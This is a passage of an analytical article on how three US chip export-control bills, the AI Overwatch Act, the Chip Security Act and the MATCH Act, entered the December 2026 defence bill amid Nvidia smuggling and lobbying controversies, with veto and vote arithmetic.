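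Lawmakers also criticised Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick over the administration's refusal to add dozens of Chinese companies to a trade blacklist. Senior White House officials reportedly discussed whether to push him out.

On 19 November Mast released records of the licences BIS had granted. The licences covered 879,868 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies, including 150,000 for Tencent and its subsidiaries and 75,000 for Alibaba, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). The committee pointed out that Tencent, Alibaba and two other approved buyers, Baidu and BYD, are on the Defense Department's 2026 list of alleged Chinese military companies. The department added some of the buyers to the list only after BIS had approved their licences.

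These records are better evidence for the AI Overwatch Act than anything in the affair, because the act would control licensed sales. The number of chips approved is about ten times what the $2.5 billion in the Super Micro case would have bought, and very close to the 900,000 that Khawam had calculated China could get under the January rule. Defenders of BIS can reply that officials approved only about a quarter of the 3.4 million chips companies had asked for, and that nobody has established how many reached China.

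Talking Points Memo's *Why Republicans Joining Dems in Pledges to Go After Chip Export Controls* (2026) reported that by 24 November many Republicans expected a bill with tighter controls, possibly with enough votes to override a veto. Senator Kevin Cramer, a North Dakota Republican, conceded that his party's interest might fade if Trump came out against the legislation. But he predicted that "Chairman Elizabeth Warren" and several Republicans on the Banking Committee would keep up the pressure. He apparently expected Warren to take over the committee.

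### Tim Scott's approval

The chair is currently Tim Scott, a South Carolina Republican. His committee has jurisdiction over export controls, so the negotiators wanted his consent before they put the three bills into the defence text. House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include them. Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the negotiators needed, according to Faisal, and he gave it on 3 December, shortly before he opened a televised hearing with Huang.

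At the hearing, Huang acknowledged that people are smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China. In August 2025 his company had called smuggling "a nonstarter". Banks accused Nvidia of spending $5 million and hiring dozens of lobbyists to fight the GAIN AI Act, then asked Huang, "now you're saying you're for it?" Huang said he did not recall the comment. If Banks described Huang's position fairly, Nvidia had stopped publicly opposing at least some restrictions, though it had been lobbying against them two months earlier.

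Warren backs all three bills. She said the United States should not send China chips or the equipment to make them, and that every exported chip "should be tagged so we can tell what country it goes to". The Chip Security Act, as it stood in June, would not guarantee tagging, because Commerce could accept audits instead.

### What is in the final text

The House published the text on 8 December. It runs to more than 4,000 pages and also covers aviation safety, forests, water projects and a ban on Chinese vehicles until at least 2042.

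The text goes further than the Remote Access Security Act on renting chips. Chris McGuire, whom Shepardson and Freifeld quote, says it would require Commerce to impose licensing on remote access, while the Act would only allow it to.

The MATCH Act's deadline is still uncertain. Faisal, writing before the text came out, says allies would have 150 days to align their controls. That figure comes from the original bill, which the April substitute changed to 240 days.

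| Bill | Position on 9 December 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | In the final defence text, with a ban on Blackwell sales for at least 18 months |
| Chip Security Act | In the final defence text |
| MATCH Act | In the final defence text, softened |
| Remote Access Security Act | Passed by the House in January, with a related provision in the defence text |
| Stop Stealing Our Chips Act | Senate version passed in May, needs a House vote by 3 January |
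| The other 18 export control bills from April | Approved in committee, not named in reports on the defence text |

Some of the smaller bills may be in the text under other headings. The US House of Representatives divides the text into nine parts, one of which is a State Department authorisation act. The April measures on the Baltic states and the cyberspace ambassador would fit there, and the last part, "Other Matters", could include measures on almost any subject. If a bill expires on 3 January, its sponsor could reintroduce it in the new Congress, but it would first need a new committee vote.

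If the staffing bills expire, BIS will have to set up chip checks, negotiate over Dutch and Japanese machines and prepare licence cases for Congress without the extra officers and engineers the committee approved in April.

### The votes still to come

As of 9 December the House had not voted on the final text, but it could do so that week. The Business Times described Congress as on track to pass the controls within days. The three bills have already got further than the GAIN AI Act, which negotiators removed before they published their final text in 2025.

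The Senate will probably need 60 votes to end debate, so some Democrats will have to support a bill that their party blocked in July. The chip provisions give them a reason to do so, but do not address any objection they had over the war in Iran.

Neither The Business Times nor Shepardson and Freifeld mention a veto threat. In July, however, Trump said he would sign no other legislation until Congress sent him the SAVE America Act, and none of the nine parts of the defence text carries that act's name. The defence bill could still become law without his signature after ten days, not counting Sundays, if Congress were still in session.

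A veto would leave Congress little time to respond. If Trump received the bill on 18 December, he could wait until 30 December to veto it, and both chambers would then have to override him by 3 January. When he vetoed the defence bill for fiscal year 2021 on 23 December 2020, the Senate completed the override on 1 January. The Congressional Research Service lists five earlier years in which a president vetoed a defence bill, and a defence bill still became law each time.

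Some Republicans expected a two-thirds majority for chip controls, but a vote to override a veto would be on the whole defence bill. If all 435 House members voted, 146 could block an override, and 212 opposed the bill in July.

### Why did these three succeed?

The committee work was necessary. By November all three bills had sponsors in both chambers and texts that lawyers had revised several times, so leaders could act within a month of the first reports about Huang. But the committee work does not explain why these three bills were chosen. Ten of the measures the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in April had no votes against them, yet reports on the final text mention none of the ten. The MATCH Act is in the final text despite eight votes against it in committee.

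The smuggling cases explain the Chip Security Act's inclusion best, since the committee approved it a week after the Super Micro charges. They are less relevant to the AI Overwatch Act, which concerns licensed sales, and to the MATCH Act, which concerns machines. The Megaspeed charges came too late to explain the result. Prosecutors announced them on 8 December, five days after Scott gave his approval, although the investigation was already public.

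Other news that had little to do with the bills also hurt Nvidia. Talking Points Memo notes that in August Ukrainian investigators found one of the company's small Jetson computers in a new Russian cruise missile. These computers are far less powerful than the chips that the AI Overwatch Act covers, and the Chip Security Act would not require checks on products made for use outside data centres.

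The three bills were on their way into the Senate's defence bill in July, months before the scandal, so The Business Times is only partly convincing when it gives most of the credit to the criticism of Huang. His answers at the Senate hearing cannot have persuaded Scott either, because Scott had approved the bills before it began.

The scandal's larger effect was probably to weaken the opposition. In September Nvidia and AMD were asking the White House for the same favour Nvidia had received in 2025. By mid-November Huang had resigned, the Speaker had endorsed limits, and removing the provisions would have looked like protecting Nvidia. Nvidia also had less to lose than a year earlier. It had told investors to expect no revenue from China, whose government was holding up the H200 anyway.

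Lobbying may still have affected the terms. The ban on Blackwell sales had no end date in June and now lasts at least 18 months, and McGuire considers the MATCH Act softer than the original. But at least one concession predates the autumn lobbying. Faisal reports that negotiators replaced a ban on servicing machines with a licence requirement, a change the April substitute had already made.

The Chip Security Act might well have reached the defence bill without the scandal, since nobody on the committee voted against it and Nvidia had reportedly told a cosponsor that it could meet the technical requirements. The scandal mattered most for the AI Overwatch Act, because that bill would take away decisions that the White House had spent the year trying to keep.
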